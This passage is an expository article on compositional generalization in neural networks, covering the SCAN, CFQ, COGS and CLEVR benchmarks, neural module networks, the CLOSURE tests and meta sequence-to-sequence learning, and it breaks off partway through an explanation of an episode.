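# Modular architectures and compositional plan vectors: reusing skills across tasks, and how they compare with pretrained language models

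## Reusing known parts in new combinations, and how this is tested

Compositional generalization is the ability to handle new combinations of parts already seen in training. For example, a person who knows what "twice" means and learns a new verb can immediately follow an instruction to do that action twice. Artificial neural networks handle new examples well when they resemble the training examples. Through the 2010s, however, they were often very bad at new combinations, and the same network could score near 100% on the first kind of test and near zero on the second.

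One way to reuse known parts in new combinations is to assemble a network from modules that each do one subtask. Another is to train a network on many small problems that all require recombination. A third is to represent each task as a vector (a list of numbers) that can be added to, or subtracted from, the vectors of other tasks. Meanwhile, general networks trained on large amounts of text became good at many of the same tests without any such design. How well the evidence supports the usual conclusion that these general networks won depends a good deal on what the tests measure.

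Suppose a robot has M skills and each task uses K of them. There are M!/(K!(M−K)!) possible selections, so twenty skills taken four at a time give 4,845 selections, or 116,280 tasks if order matters. Five tasks are enough to show each of the twenty skills once, but training on all 116,280 is impractical. The robot's coverage (the share of possible combinations that appear in training) will therefore be small, and it has to handle the rest by reusing skills.

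### The systematicity challenge

Doubts about whether neural networks can recombine known parts predate the tests, and the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn gave these doubts their classic form in 1988. They argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that human language is systematic, meaning that anyone who can understand one sentence can also understand certain others. A native English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John, whereas a tourist who memorises entries from a phrase book might know only one of the two. The obvious explanation is that sentences have parts, that "John" and "the girl" fit on either side of "loves", and that each word means about the same thing wherever it stands. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought the same must be true of thoughts, and so of whatever represents them in the mind. The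 neural networks of their day linked states by learned strengths of association and had no such parts, so they did not explain why a mind that can have one of these thoughts can always have the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed at most that a network might implement a system of symbols.

Meeting the systematicity challenge requires an explanation as well as correct behaviour. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) illustrates this with a language of exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A network could store the four as a list and never make a mistake, but the list would not explain why every speaker of the language knows all four sentences and none knows only three. Paul Smolensky, one of Fodor and Pylyshyn's main opponents in the 1980s debate, rejected their conclusion that networks merely implement symbolic systems. He accepted,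 however, that systematicity follows almost automatically from using symbols and takes real ingenuity to achieve in a network.

The experiments that follow measure only behaviour, meaning whether a network gives the right output for a combination it has not seen. The survey *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) distinguishes this from representational systematicity. A network that fails these tests has not met the 1988 challenge, but a perfect score does not show that it has.

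### SCAN: commands into actions

Three decades later Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, turned the argument into an experiment that anyone could rerun. Their dataset, SCAN, pairs commands in a tiny fragment of English with the sequences of actions that carry them out. It has thirteen words and six actions: WALK, LOOK, RUN, JUMP and the two turns, LTURN and RTURN. A command such as "jump" is a primitive, a smallest reusable unit. Fixed rules translate everything else. Take "jump around right twice":

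1. "x twice" means x followed by x again. Here x is "jump around right".
2. For any of the four verbs u, "u around right" means a right turn and then u, four times over.
3. "jump" means JUMP.

So the inner phrase becomes RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP, and "twice" doubles it to sixteen actions.

The rules also determine the size of the dataset. Each of the four verbs can stand alone. Those verbs and "turn" can also be followed by "left" or "right", either directly or with "opposite" or "around" in between, which gives 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 more phrases and 34 in all. Any phrase can occur once, twice or thrice, so there are 102 simple commands. Joining two simple commands with "and" or "after" gives another 2 × 102 × 102 = 20,808, so nearly all of the 20,910 commands are pairs of simple ones.

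Lake and Baroni trained recurrent sequence-to-sequence models on these commands. In these models, one network reads the command word by word and compresses it into a vector, and a second network uses that vector to produce the actions one at a time. Lake and Baroni tried 180 configurations, with five runs each, and the best overall was a two-layer LSTM (long short-term memory, a recurrent network with gates that control what it retains).

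SCAN's split, the way its data is divided into training and test examples, makes it a test of compositional generalization. *Rearranging the Familiar* (Loula, Baroni and Lake, 2018) reused the winning LSTM on further splits, including the two in the "around right" rows here.

| Split | What training leaves out | A test command | LSTM accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | a random fifth of all commands | "jump opposite right after walk around right thrice" | 99.7% |
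| Length | every command that needs more than 22 actions | "jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice" | 13.8% |
| Add jump | every command with "jump", except the word alone | "jump twice" | 0.08% |
| Jump around right | every command with that phrase | "jump around right and walk" | 98.4% |
| Around right | "around right" after any verb | "walk around right" | 2.5% |

On the random split, the LSTM trained on only 4% of the commands and still got about 93% of the rest right. This is impressive recombination to some degree, but the network only had to join familiar halves in new pairs. Lake and Baroni found that even with a 2% sample, every simple command in the test set, alone or as half of a pair, had already occurred in training.

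In the "add jump" split, which made the paper famous, the network trained on many combinations such as "run twice" and "walk twice" but was given "jump" only as a bare word, which made up about a tenth of training. Training accuracy was above 99.5%, but on commands combining "jump" with other words, the best of all 180 configurations reached only 1.2%. The same procedure with "turn left" in place of "jump" gave 90%. Lake and Baroni's explanation is that the action LTURN appears in the answers to many other commands, such as "walk left", so the network is trained on it in context, whereas JUMP occurs only in answer to the lone word. The network's internal vectors fit this explanation. The vector for "run" was close to that for "look" (a cosine similarity of 0.73, where 1 means the same direction), while the nearest neighbour of "jump" was "run", at only 0.15. Adding eight combined "jump" commands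 to the training set raised accuracy to 38%, and adding thirty-two raised it to 88%, though a learner that had the rule would need none.

This can be read as a failure to learn a new word properly, with little to do with composition. Loula and colleagues took that view, so they built splits from words that appear often in training. In their "around right" split, the network has seen "around left", "right" and "opposite right" many times, and only the use of "around" with "right" after a verb is new. It scored 2.5%. Once training included "around right" with a single verb, the network extended the phrase to other verbs almost perfectly. So it could apply a known pattern to new verbs, but it could not work out the pattern from its component words. It also made strange mistakes, such as translating "jump right after walk around right" correctly but getting "walk around right" alone wrong, with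 one of the four turns to the left.

Lake and Baroni raise the objection that their training and test data come from different distributions, which every textbook advises against. They answer that the difference is superficial, because a learner that had extracted the rule "x twice means x x" would find the two sets much alike. They also offer limited evidence that the problem extends beyond toy languages. After they added a thousand copies of "I am daxy" to an English–French training set, the network correctly translated only one of eight simple sentences containing the invented adjective. It translated all eight correctly with "tired", which had appeared in 80 different constructions in training.

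*Jump to better conclusions* (Bastings and colleagues, 2018) showed that success on SCAN does not necessarily demonstrate strong generalization. This matters when interpreting later results, because many specialised systems, and more recently pretrained ones, have done far better than the 2018 networks on some SCAN splits but poorly on others.

### CFQ: splitting the data on principle

Holding out "jump" or long commands relies on intuition about which gaps between training and test data are interesting. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) introduced a way to measure the gap. Its dataset, Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ), has 239,357 English questions, mostly about films and the people who make them. The model has to turn each question into a query, in the language SPARQL, that would fetch the answer from Freebase, a public database of facts.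 With names replaced by placeholders, "Was M0 a screenwriter" becomes `select count(*) where {M0 a ns:film.writer}`. The program that generates CFQ uses 443 rules, compared with 38 for SCAN, and records which rules it used for each question.

Keysers and colleagues test whether a model can recombine known parts by using a record of the rules that produced each example. An atom is a single rule, and a compound is a combination of rules within one example. They look for splits in which atoms are about equally frequent in the training and test sets and compounds differ as much as possible. For example, if training contains "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", then "Who produced Inception?" is a fair but hard test because it combines familiar atoms into a new compound.

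Compound divergence measures how much the compounds in the training and test sets differ. It is 1 minus the sum, over all compounds, of p^0.1 × q^0.9, where p is a compound's (weighted) share of the training set and q is its share of the test set. Because the exponent on p is so small, whether a compound occurs in training matters much more than how often. A share of 1% makes p^0.1 about 0.63, while a share of zero makes it zero. For atoms both exponents are 0.5, which penalises differences in frequency as well. A greedy search adds examples to the training or test set, keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02 while increasing compound divergence. The result is called a maximum compound divergence (MCD) split. On SCAN these splits reach a compound divergence of about 0.74, against 0.44 for a split by output length and 0.05 for a random one.

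Keysers and colleagues tested an LSTM with attention, a transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a variant of the transformer. All three answered more than 97% of CFQ questions correctly on a random split, but only 15% to 19% on MCD splits. On SCAN, the transformer's accuracy fell from 100% to 1.1%. Accuracy fell steadily as compound divergence rose, and this divergence accounted for 81–88% of the variation in accuracy across splits, compared with 11–22% for differences in length between training and test examples. That is fairly good evidence that the new combinations cause the difficulty and that length, which is often blamed, contributes less. The most common error was to drop a clause, such as "executive produced" in a question about who executive produced and edited three films.

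The drawback of MCD splits is that nobody can describe in plain words what they hold out. A compound may also occur a few times in training and still count towards a high divergence.

### COGS: new words in old structures, and new structures

*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) tests models on 21 hand-picked gaps between training and test sentences that a linguist would recognise. The model maps an English sentence to a logical form, a formula that states who did what. For "A hedgehog ate the cake", the formula contains a hedgehog x₁, a cake x₄ and an eating event x₂, along with `eat.agent(x₂, x₁)` and `eat.theme(x₂, x₄)`. The subscripts are the positions of the words, counting from zero. In training, "hedgehog" appears only as a subject, but at test time the model is given "The baby liked the hedgehog", where it is the object. For a gap of this kind, only one of the 24,155 training examples includes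 the word being tested.

The hedgehog case tests lexical generalization, in which a familiar word fills a position in a familiar structure where it did not appear in training. In structural generalization, the sentence structure itself is new. For example, training includes "Noah ate the cake on the plate", where "on the plate" modifies the object, and the test includes "The cake on the table burned", where "on the table" modifies the subject. Two other structural cases involve nesting ("Emma said that Noah knew that…"), with up to two levels in training and three to twelve in the test.

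Transformers and LSTMs scored 96–99% on ordinary test sentences but averaged only 16–35% on sentences that combined known parts in new ways, and these lower scores varied widely between runs that differed only in their random starting point. Nearly all of their success on the new combinations came from the lexical cases. They scored at or close to zero on the structural cases, failing even at three to five levels of nesting, which people can follow. A transformer five times larger did no better. Training on a hundred introductory examples of each word instead of one helped a lot, but this is possible only for the lexical cases.

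Only three of the 21 cases in COGS are structural. Each case has 1,000 test sentences, so a model that solved every lexical case and no structural one would score about 86%. *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models* (2022) describes lexical generalization as "smart template filling". This seems a little harsh, since the networks of 2020 could not reliably fill the templates either, but the distinction between lexical and structural generalization is worth keeping.

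### CLEVR: questions about pictures

*CLEVR* (Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues, 2016) tests language together with images. It contains 100,000 rendered images of simple scenes, each with three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders in various sizes, colours and materials, and almost a million generated questions about them, such as "Are there an equal number of large things and metal spheres?". Each question comes with a small program that gives the correct steps for answering it. For "How many red things are there?", the program is `count(filter_color(red, scene()))`, which takes all the objects, keeps the red ones and counts them. Because these steps are provided, CLEVR became the natural benchmark for networks made of modules.

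The ordinary CLEVR test set uses the same 90 families of questions as the training set, so a high score there is weak evidence that a model can handle new combinations. Johnson and colleagues tested this in a separate experiment. They trained models on scenes where cubes were always gray, blue, brown or yellow and cylinders were always red, green, purple or cyan, then tested them with the two palettes swapped. Spheres came in all eight colours throughout and served as a control. The best model's accuracy fell from 85% to 51% on questions about the colour of cubes and cylinders, but did not fall on questions about the colour of spheres. Although the training scenes included both red objects and cubes, the model had apparently learned that cubes are not red.

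### Where reuse can come from

Lake and Baroni ended their paper with two suggestions. The first was to train a network on many learning problems governed by similar rules, so that it learns how to learn them. The second was to give the network more structure, such as a set of functions, one per word, that it would learn to apply and combine. In *From Frege to ChatGPT*, Russin, McGrath and colleagues (2024) organise their review of the field around the same two approaches, architecture and learning to learn.

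Reuse can come from the structure of the network, from the training regime, or from how the system represents the task. Neural module networks build it into the structure, using a plan, or layout, that specifies which modules an input needs and how to connect them. Meta sequence-to-sequence learning uses the training regime, in which an ordinary-looking network goes through a long series of small problems, each with its own worked examples. For representations, *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (An and Du, 2026) expresses the requirement as an equation. The representation of a combined expression should equal some fixed operation on the representations of its parts, so that a network's vector for "jump twice" follows from its vector for "jump". In the paper's small transformers, trained on SCAN-like commands with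 noise words mixed in, the size of the departure from this equation predicted accuracy on new combinations fairly well (R² = 0.73). Compositional plan vectors use the simplest such operation, addition.

These designs are specialised architectures in the loose sense that researchers shaped their structure or training to get compositional generalization. The main alternative is to pretrain a general network on a large amount of general data, typically by having it predict missing or upcoming words in text. Fine-tuning then continues the training on examples of one particular task, which changes the weights further. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged and puts instructions, perhaps with a few worked examples, into the input. Furrer, van Zee and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, describe the hope that pretraining gives the model general knowledge of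 syntax and the world that it can use in every later task. Pretraining overlaps with the training-regime approach. Russin and colleagues argue that pretraining on text is itself a kind of learning to learn, since text is full of small problems that come with their own examples.

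## Neural module networks: a network assembled for each question

A neural module network keeps a set of small networks, called modules, and connects some of them into a larger network for each input. Researchers first used the idea for visual question answering, in which a system gives a short answer to a question about an image. *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) starts from the fact that such questions share parts. "Where is the dog?" overlaps with "what color is the dog?" and with "where is the cat?". If one module finds dogs, another finds cats, a third names places and a fourth names colors, then training on these three questions should be enough to answer "what color is the cat?".

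### One question, step by step

The 2015 system answers "what color is the dog?" as follows:

1. The Stanford Parser, a standard tool for analysing grammar, marks how the words relate to each other. The system keeps the relations connected to the question word, drops words such as "is" and "the", and is left with the expression `color(dog)`.
2. Fixed rules turn this expression into a layout. Innermost terms become "find" modules. The outermost term becomes a "describe" module, or a "measure" module if the answer is yes or no. Anything in between becomes "transform" if it has one argument and "combine" if it has two. Here the layout is `describe[color](find[dog])`.
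3. An image-recognition network converts the picture into a grid of feature vectors, with one vector xₖ for each position k.
4. The find module multiplies each xₖ by a weight vector u that belongs to the word "dog", which gives a score hₖ = u·xₖ for every position. This grid of scores is an attention map, and after training its values are high where the dog is.
5. The describe module averages the feature vectors, weighted by the attention map, so that the dog's features dominate. A learned layer turns the average into a probability for each possible answer, such as "brown".

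A separate LSTM processes the whole question and produces its own answer probabilities, which the system combines with the module network's in a weighted geometric average. The LSTM recovers information that the parser discards. For example, the parser turns both "what is flying?" and "what are flying?" into `what(fly)`, although one answer should be "kite" and the other "kites". The LSTM also learns that bears are usually brown, which helps when the image is unclear.

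The 2015 paper calls these modules attend, re-attend, combine, classify and measure. Feng, in *Neural Module Networks*, a set of course slides, lists the names from the version published a year later, which are the ones used here. The 2015 paper describes the modules mostly in words, but a follow-up by the same group, Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering*, gives explicit formulas for a very similar set:

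| Module | Input | Output | Closest formula in the 2016 follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| find[dog] | image | attention map | softmax(a ⊙ σ(Bv ⊕ CX ⊕ d)) |
| transform[above] | attention map | attention map | softmax(a ⊙ σ(Bv ⊕ CX ⊕ Dx̄ ⊕ e)) |
| combine[and] | two attention maps | attention map | h¹ ⊙ h² |
| describe[color] | image and attention map | answer probabilities | softmax(A σ(Bx̄ + v)) |
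| measure[is] | attention map | answer probabilities | softmax((max h) a + b) |

X holds the image features, h is an attention map, and x̄ = Σ hₖxₖ is the average of the features weighted by h. The vector v belongs to the word in square brackets. The function σ replaces negative numbers with zero, and softmax turns scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The symbols ⊙ and ⊕ mean elementwise multiplication and addition. The remaining letters are learned weights. Each type of module has its own weights and uses them for every word, so find[dog] and find[cat] differ only in v.

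Among the 2015 modules, transform is a pair of fully connected layers that turn one attention map into another without using the image. Combine is learned, so combine[except] can keep the regions that are active in one map and inactive in the other. The values in an attention map do not have to add up to 1, so the measure module can count objects as well as detect them.

A longer question uses more of the available modules. For "Is there a red shape above a circle?" the layout is `measure[is](combine[and](find[red], transform[above](find[circle])))`. One find module maps the red shapes and another maps the circles. The transform module shifts the circle map upwards, the combine module keeps the places where the shifted map and the red map overlap, and the measure module outputs yes if anything is left.

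The training data consist only of images, questions and answers, with no labels for where the dog is or what find[dog] should compute. Training adjusts all the modules together to make the right answers more probable. At the start, find[dog] is no better at finding dogs than at finding couches. It learns to find dogs because the same weights have to work in every question that mentions a dog.

### Results on shapes and photographs

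Andreas and colleagues thought that most questions in existing photograph datasets were too simple to test composition, so they built SHAPES, which has 244 yes-or-no questions about simple arrangements of coloured shapes, and 15,616 images. The module network answered 90.6% correctly. A general network that combined image features with an LSTM got 65.3%, barely more than the 63.0% from always giving the most common answer. In a second experiment, they removed every question that needs six modules from the training set. The module network still answered 89.7% of those questions correctly, compared with 85.2% when training included them. This is good early evidence that modules can work in larger assemblies than those in training, though the SHAPES questions need only eight different modules.

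The results on photographs were much less impressive. The VQA dataset has more than 200,000 images, each with three questions written by people. The full system reached 55.1% accuracy, compared with 54.1% for the best earlier system. Without the LSTM, the modules scored 42.7% on the development part of the test, less than the 48.8% of an LSTM that never saw the image. Much of the system's accuracy therefore came from knowing which answers usually go with which questions. The layouts for this dataset had at most four modules.

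The parser was another weakness. It turned "Are these people most likely experiencing a work day?" into `be(people, likely)`, when the useful expression was `is(people, work)`. Gonzalez's lecture slides, *Neural Modular Networks*, reproduce another example, a question about where a tabby cat watches a horse eating hay. The parser produced the layout `describe[where](find[watch])`, which leaves out the cat, the horse and the hay. The system answered "pen", but the correct answer was "barn".

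### Learning to predict the layout

The 2016 follow-up also learned to choose layouts, though only from a handful that a parser proposes for each question. A small network scores these candidates. Choosing one layout is a discrete step with no gradient, so Andreas and colleagues trained the scoring network with a reinforcement-learning rule instead of ordinary backpropagation. The system samples a layout, runs the resulting network and uses the log-probability of the correct answer as the reward, so layouts that lead to good answers become more likely. The same modules also worked on a database of US geography, with database entries in place of image positions. For example, "What cities are in Georgia?" became `and(find[city], relate[in](lookup[Georgia]))`.

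Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Reason*, removed the parser at test time. Their End-to-End Module Networks predict the layout with a sequence-to-sequence model. Any layout can be written as a flat list in which each module comes after its inputs, so `count(relocate(find()))` becomes find, relocate, count. One LSTM reads the question and a second writes this list one module at a time. At each step the second LSTM also produces a set of weights over the words of the question, and the module receives the weighted average of the word vectors. A single find module can therefore take something like "matte ball" as input, replacing separate modules such as find[ball], which had a fixed vector. Other modules changed too. For example, "and" takes the smaller of two attention values at each position, and "or" takes the larger.

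Training must adjust the layout predictor and the modules together. For a question q and a sampled layout l with answer loss L, the gradient is the average of L·∇log p(l|q) + ∇L. The first term lowers the probability of layouts with a high loss, and the second term is ordinary backpropagation through the assembled network. Hu and colleagues subtract a running average of past losses from L in the first term to make the gradient estimate less noisy.

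Predicting layouts is hard to learn from scratch, because a good layout is of little use while the modules are still untrained. Training therefore began with behavioural cloning, in which the layout predictor learns to imitate layouts from an "expert". For CLEVR, the expert was a set of hand-written rules that converted the program supplied with each question into a layout. The system then searched for better layouts without the expert.

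| System | Expert layouts in training | CLEVR accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked attention (a general network) | no | 68.5% |
| End-to-end modules, search from scratch | no | 69.0% |
| 2015 module network | yes | 72.1% |
| End-to-end modules, cloning only | yes | 78.9% |
| End-to-end modules, cloning then search | yes | 83.7% |

The best version makes errors on 16.3% of questions, compared with 31.5% for stacked attention, a reduction the paper reports as nearly 50%. The search after cloning helped most on questions that compare the colours of two objects, raising accuracy from 52.5% to 82.8%. In one case, the system learned to add a filter module that removed attention from empty parts of the scene before a comparison.

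The table also shows that without expert layouts, the module network did about as well as stacked attention, and it was at chance on questions that compare two objects' attributes. The attention model was given no information about the right steps, so the main comparison measures the combined effect of modules and expert layouts. On VQA's photographs, where the expert layouts came from a parser, the module network scored 64.9%. The winner of the 2016 VQA challenge, a general network, scored 64.7% with the same image features.

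### General networks catch up on ordinary questions

General networks soon did far better than 83.7% on CLEVR. FiLM (feature-wise linear modulation) adds an LSTM to a standard image network. The LSTM reads the question and outputs numbers that scale and shift the features in each block, so the question changes the processing without changing the wiring. MAC (memory, attention and composition) repeats an identical unit, twelve times by default. Each unit focuses on some of the question's words, uses them to read from the image, and updates a memory.

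In *CLOSURE* (2019), Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues trained these networks and later module networks on CLEVR under similar conditions. MAC reached 98.5% accuracy and FiLM 97.0%. Tensor-NMN, a module network that Johnson and colleagues designed in 2017, reached 97.9%. Its modules all have nearly the same internal structure and pass full grids of features to each other, whereas the modules in earlier networks passed attention maps.

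These scores show that a network can answer long, many-step questions of the kinds it was trained on without modules or a layout. Like all ordinary CLEVR scores, they are weak evidence of how well a network handles new combinations. Scores on photographs have a similar problem. *Visual Question Answering* (Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) credits models pretrained on large collections of images and text, such as ViLBERT and VisualBERT, with a significant rise in accuracy on this task. But Hu and colleagues had already pointed out that a system can do well on many such benchmarks by memorising which answers go with which questions.

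### SQOOP: a tree generalizes and a chain does not

*Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues, 2018) tests the claim that modules can be recombined. Its dataset, SQOOP (Spatial Queries On Object Pairs), shows five letters or digits scattered over a small image and asks whether X is left of, right of, above or below Y. With 36 characters and 4 relations, there are 36 × 35 × 4 = 5,040 questions. In the hardest version, each X appears in training with only one Y, so the network trains on 144 questions, spread over a million images, and is tested on the other 4,896. Every character and relation occurs in training, and only the pairs are new. The images also contain decoys. If the answer to "is A left of B?" is no, the image still has an A that is left of something else, and a B with something else to its left.

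A module network for this task needs three modules, one for each element of the question. Bahdanau and colleagues connected them in three ways:

- In the tree, module 1 receives the image and the word X, module 2 receives the image and the word Y, and module 3 receives both of their outputs and the relation.
- In the chain, module 1 receives the image and X, module 2 receives module 1's output and Y, and module 3 receives module 2's output and the relation.
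- The chain with shortcuts is the same as the chain, except that every module also receives the image.

The tree solved even the hardest version almost perfectly. The chain performed barely above chance on it and still failed when each X had 18 partners in training. The chain had enough capacity for the task, since it learned it easily when training covered all the pairs. Five chain networks trained on the hardest version hardly agreed on the test questions, which suggests that they were mostly guessing outside the training pairs. The chain with shortcuts did about as well as the general networks. On the hardest version, MAC got 13.7% of questions wrong on average and FiLM 34.7%, although both got less than 1% wrong when training covered every pair.

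The paper's explanation is that in a tree, modules 1 and 2 can learn to locate objects, and module 3 can learn to compare locations whatever the objects are. In a chain, module 2 has to find Y in a signal that module 1 has already altered for X, and in the hardest version it is trained on very few such pairings. MAC's results fit this explanation. In 3 of its 15 runs the error rate was only about 0.5%, and in the successful runs some units attended strongly to X and others to Y. So a general network can sometimes learn to process X and Y separately, but not reliably.

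The tree's success depends on someone knowing that a tree is the right layout. Bahdanau and colleagues therefore let the network choose between tree and chain during training, in the style of End-to-End Module Networks, and varied the initial probability of the tree. Starting at 0.9, the network always settled on the tree and had an error rate under 0.5%. Starting at 0.1 on the hardest version, it stayed with the chain and had an error rate of 32% or 48%, depending on the type of module. Starting at 0.5, the network converged to the tree with one type of module, but with the other it had not settled on either layout after 200,000 training steps. The training data probably give little reason to prefer the tree, because both layouts can fit the training questions. On a real problem, the number of possible layouts is enormous, so the right one would usually start with a probability well below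 0.1.

They also fixed the tree and let each module learn which words of the question to use. On the hardest version the error rate averaged 27%, because modules 1 and 2 often failed to divide X and Y between them. With two partners for each X instead of one, 9 out of 10 runs were almost perfect, compared with 1 out of 10 for MAC. So learned module networks still had an advantage over a general network, as long as training was slightly more varied.

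### CLOSURE: new templates defeat the modules themselves

SQOOP has only one form of question. *CLOSURE* returned to the richer questions of CLEVR, which identify objects mainly by position ("the cube left of the ball") or by a matching property ("the cube that is the same size as the ball"). CLEVR never uses matching phrases in some of the places where it uses positional ones. Bahdanau and colleagues put matching phrases in those places, creating seven new types of question with 3,600 test questions each. The new questions use only words and operations that appear in training.

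The "correct layout" columns give results when the network received the true program for each question. In the last column, the network used a program from its own sequence-to-sequence predictor, which was trained on all 700,000 CLEVR questions and their programs.

| New type of question | FiLM | MAC | Tensor-NMN, correct layout | Vector-NMN, correct layout | Vector-NMN, predicted layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
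| Positional phrase inside a matching phrase | 93.4% | 99.0% | 98.1% | 98.5% | 97.2% |
| Matching phrase inside a positional phrase | 62.0% | 76.8% | 79.3% | 98.7% | 97.3% |
| Comparison of a matched object with a simple one | 66.2% | 65.3% | 90.7% | 98.5% | 95.3% |
| Comparison of a matched object with one given by position | 65.8% | 66.2% | 91.2% | 98.4% | 94.4% |
| Positional phrase "and" matching phrase | 41.4% | 63.7% | 64.9% | 86.3% | 32.5% |
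| Simple phrase "or" matching phrase | 34.4% | 75.2% | 44.8% | 91.5% | 64.9% |
| Positional phrase "or" matching phrase | 35.2% | 70.4% | 47.9% | 88.6% | 47.4% |

Tensor-NMN scored between 93% and 99% on the most similar questions in CLEVR. Even with the correct layout, its accuracy fell to 45% on "or" questions with a matching phrase, which is worse than MAC, a network without any layout. This is a serious problem for the whole approach, because modules were meant to be freely recombined. Modules trained jointly can apparently come to depend on the particular modules they were combined with in training.

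Bahdanau and colleagues suspected the connections between the modules. A grid of features can carry a great deal of information, including details that only the usual neighbours know how to use. They therefore designed Vector-NMN, in which each module passes on a single vector. The module with function p receives the vectors from its input modules and combines them with a vector for p. From these it computes scales γ and shifts β, as in FiLM, and applies them to the image features x:

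1. h₁ = σ(U₁ ∗ (γ₁ ⊙ x ⊕ β₁))
2. h₂ = σ(U₂ ∗ (γ₂ ⊙ h₁ ⊕ β₂) + x)
3. output = the maximum of h₂ over all positions, separately for each feature

Here ∗ is convolution, and all modules share the filters U₁ and U₂. Every module has direct access to the image, so its inputs only need to specify what to look for. With the correct layout, this design was as accurate on nearly all the tests as on ordinary CLEVR questions, except on the "and" questions, where it scored 86% against 98%. Neither giving Tensor-NMN's modules direct access to the image nor using the FiLM-style design without the final maximum was enough to close the gap. The narrow connection between modules therefore seems to matter most.

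The last column shows that good modules do not help if the layout is wrong. The predictor is a sequence-to-sequence model like those that failed on SCAN, and it failed here in a similar way. NS-VQA, a system that runs the predicted program with exact symbolic operations, scores 100% on ordinary CLEVR questions but only 33% on the "and" questions. Its program predictor must be the cause, since the other steps do not depend on the wording. Results on the "and" and "or" tests varied between runs, with standard deviations of up to 28 points. Language models that write the layout as a program later replaced these predictors.

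Accuracy improved considerably when Bahdanau and colleagues added 36 examples of each new question type to the training set, 252 in all. When the examples came with their programs, Vector-NMN was about as accurate on six of the seven tests as on similar CLEVR questions, while MAC fell 5 to 20 points short on six. When the examples came without programs, Vector-NMN scored only 41% on the "and" questions, because the search never tried the right program. MAC, which has no program to find, reached 93%. So the module network needs fewer examples if it can find the layout, but otherwise it can fail to learn the new questions.

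### How many modules to have

Designers of a module network also have to decide how much each module should do. One module could handle every colour, with the colour as an input, or each colour could have its own module. D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix (2021), in *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?*, varied this choice at three stages: the image encoder, which extracts features from the picture; the intermediate modules, which the layout connects; and the classifier, which produces the answer. At each stage they used one module for everything, one for each group of related sub-tasks (such as all the colours), or one for each sub-task (such as "red"). They gave every network the correct layout, so only the modules differed.

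The main dataset, VQA-MNIST, contains images of the 10 handwritten digits in 5 colours, 3 sizes and 3 levels of brightness. These 21 attribute values form 450 combinations. Models were trained on a limited selection of combinations, in which every value occurred at least a set number of times, and tested on combinations absent from training. The number of training examples was always 210,000, so only their variety changed.

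Every design scored close to 100% on familiar combinations. On new ones, the networks with an image encoder for each group of sub-tasks did best, by about 15 points in some cases. Networks with a single module at every stage did worst, and those with a module for every sub-task at every stage were also clearly worse than the grouped ones. When only the image encoder varied, one encoder per sub-task was worse than one per group but better than a single shared one. Training on ten times as many examples of the same combinations did not improve accuracy on new ones, so the weaker results with one module per sub-task do not seem to come from each module getting too little training data. D'Amario and colleagues leave the cause open.

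How finely a network should be divided into modules also depends on the task. On SQOOP with five objects in each image, networks with a single shared intermediate module and networks with a separate one for each sub-task both scored above 99%. D'Amario and colleagues made the dataset harder by showing only the two objects in the question, so that each object appeared in training with just one other. On this version, networks with separate modules scored 88.5%, against 84% for those with a shared module. FiLM scored 77% and MAC 66%, though neither was given a correct layout.

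They also applied the idea to the CLEVR test with swapped colour palettes for cubes and cylinders, replacing Vector-NMN's single image encoder with eight, for groups such as colours, shapes and spatial relations. Accuracy on the swapped palettes rose from 73.2% to 77.3%, and on questions about an object's shape from 40% to 52%. But accuracy on the familiar palettes fell from 98.0% to 94.4%, and accuracy on questions that compare two objects' shapes fell by ten points on the swapped palettes. Even the best version scored far lower on the swapped palettes than on the familiar ones. Layouts do not address this problem, because the image encoder must still recognise a red cube after training only on cubes of other colours.

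D'Amario and colleagues chose the groups by hand and suggest that a practical system should find them automatically. A pilot experiment indicated that their more modular networks can lose accuracy when the training questions cover only some of the possible layouts, as is usually the case outside synthetic datasets.

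## Meta sequence-to-sequence learning: training on many small problems

A module network needs a good layout, and someone usually has to provide good layouts during training. Another approach keeps the network's structure fairly ordinary and changes the training. Lake (2019), in *Compositional generalization through meta sequence-to-sequence learning*, tried this on SCAN. His network trains on 10,000 small problems, or episodes. Each episode has a support set of commands paired with their correct actions, and a set of queries, which are commands the network has to answer using those examples. A word's meaning can change between episodes, so the network cannot rely on what "jump" meant last time. Lake calls this meta-training because the network practises learning new meanings instead of learning one fixed set.

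### One episode, step by step

Suppose the support set shows how to "run twice", "walk twice", "look twice" and "jump", and the query is "jump twice". The network answers as follows:

1. An LSTM reads each support command. Its final state is a vector Kᵢ, the key for example i.
2. A second LSTM reads the matching actions, such as RUN RUN. Its final state is a vector Vᵢ, the value for example i. The keys and values together make up the network's memory.
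3. The first LSTM then reads the query. This time the network keeps the state after every word, so "jump twice" produces two vectors, h₁ and h₂, which form the rows of a matrix Q.
4. Each query vector retrieves information from the memory by attention: M = softmax(QKᵀ/√m) V.
5. The network combines each query vector with the information it retrieved, Cₜ = tanh(W[hₜ; Mₜ]), where W is a matrix of learned weights and the square brackets join two vectors end to end.
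6. A third LSTM, the decoder, writes the actions one at a time. Before each action it uses attention again, this time over the rows of C, so it can go back to the row for "jump" as often as it needs to.

In step 4, the product QKᵀ measures how well each word of the query matches each support command. Dividing by √m, where m is the length of the vectors (200 here), keeps the scores moderate. Each row of M is a weighted average of the stored values, in which the best-matching examples count most.

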